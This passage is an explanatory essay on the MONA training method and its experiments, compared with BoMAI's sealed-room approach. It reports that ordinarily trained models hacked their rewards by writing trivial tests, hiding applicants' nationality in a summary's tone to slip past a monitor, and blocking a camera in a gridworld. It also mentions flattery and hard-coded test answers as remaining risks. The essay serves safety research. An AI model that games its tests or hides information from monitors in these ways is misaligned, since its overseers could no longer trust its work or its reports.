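Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the myopia but do without the sealed room. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus the rewards expected at later steps. At step *i*, a MONA agent learns to maximize only

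$$r^I_i+r^A_i$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's approval. The approval estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer therefore does the looking ahead, and the agent is not rewarded for strategies whose value the overseer can't see.

The approval can come from a person, a trained model or a prediction market, but it must not depend on what happens after the action. In the cancer example, experts could approve an experiment because it looked promising. The laboratory would run it, and the agent would see the result before proposing the next experiment. Nobody would have to be locked in, and the agent's approval would never depend on the result.

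Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as Cohen and colleagues. They prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state, immediate reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but it has no incentive for "multi-step reward hacking", an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to get the high reward.

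The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

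In the second environment, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Monitor penalties were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 for both methods, so the penalties didn't distinguish them. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same. MONA scored roughly as well as a model could without using nationality. These results come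 from five seeds.

The third environment was a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Each block pushed into the hole added 1 to the reward, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both blocks, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the MONA agent needed a longer planning horizon to do well, but even with large noise it performed well at some horizon without cheating.

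In the version of the loan experiment most relevant to the cancer test, the researchers let a fixed copy of a model make the decision and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, this time for the fixed model to use. It was still myopic, but the approval it received now depended on the consequences of its action. Approving a compound after seeing its laboratory result would bring back the same kind of incentive.

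The experiments are small. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and the model is old by current standards. In the programming task, the reward gave the MONA agent no reason to write trivial tests, but no reason to write thorough ones either, so its good tests probably came partly from the model's existing tendencies. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't rule out longer-term aims from another source.

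MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step either. A model can still flatter a user or hard-code the expected answers to the tests. The researchers advise making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately, which is also a sensible rule for BoMAI's episodes.

MONA can also reduce performance, because the overseer won't reward a good strategy that he can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to learn a move like "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled top players until they understood it after the game. They intended MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, and didn't recommend it for the systems of that time.

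Without a room, the overseer also has to be careful about how he reaches his judgement. Farquhar and colleagues would allow approval to come from an entire research project. If that project took six months, people could act on the agent's text in the meantime, and the outcomes could influence those giving the approval. That would make it hard to enforce a rule against using outcomes.

BoMAI could be used in nearly the same way as MONA. An operator who rates a proposal by how useful he expects it to be is giving non-myopic approval, and the room keeps him from acting on the proposal until he has finished. This protection matters most when judging takes hours and the agent could use that time to achieve something through other people. When the judgement is quick and the person making it has no chance to act on the text first, MONA gives much of the same protection without a sealed room.
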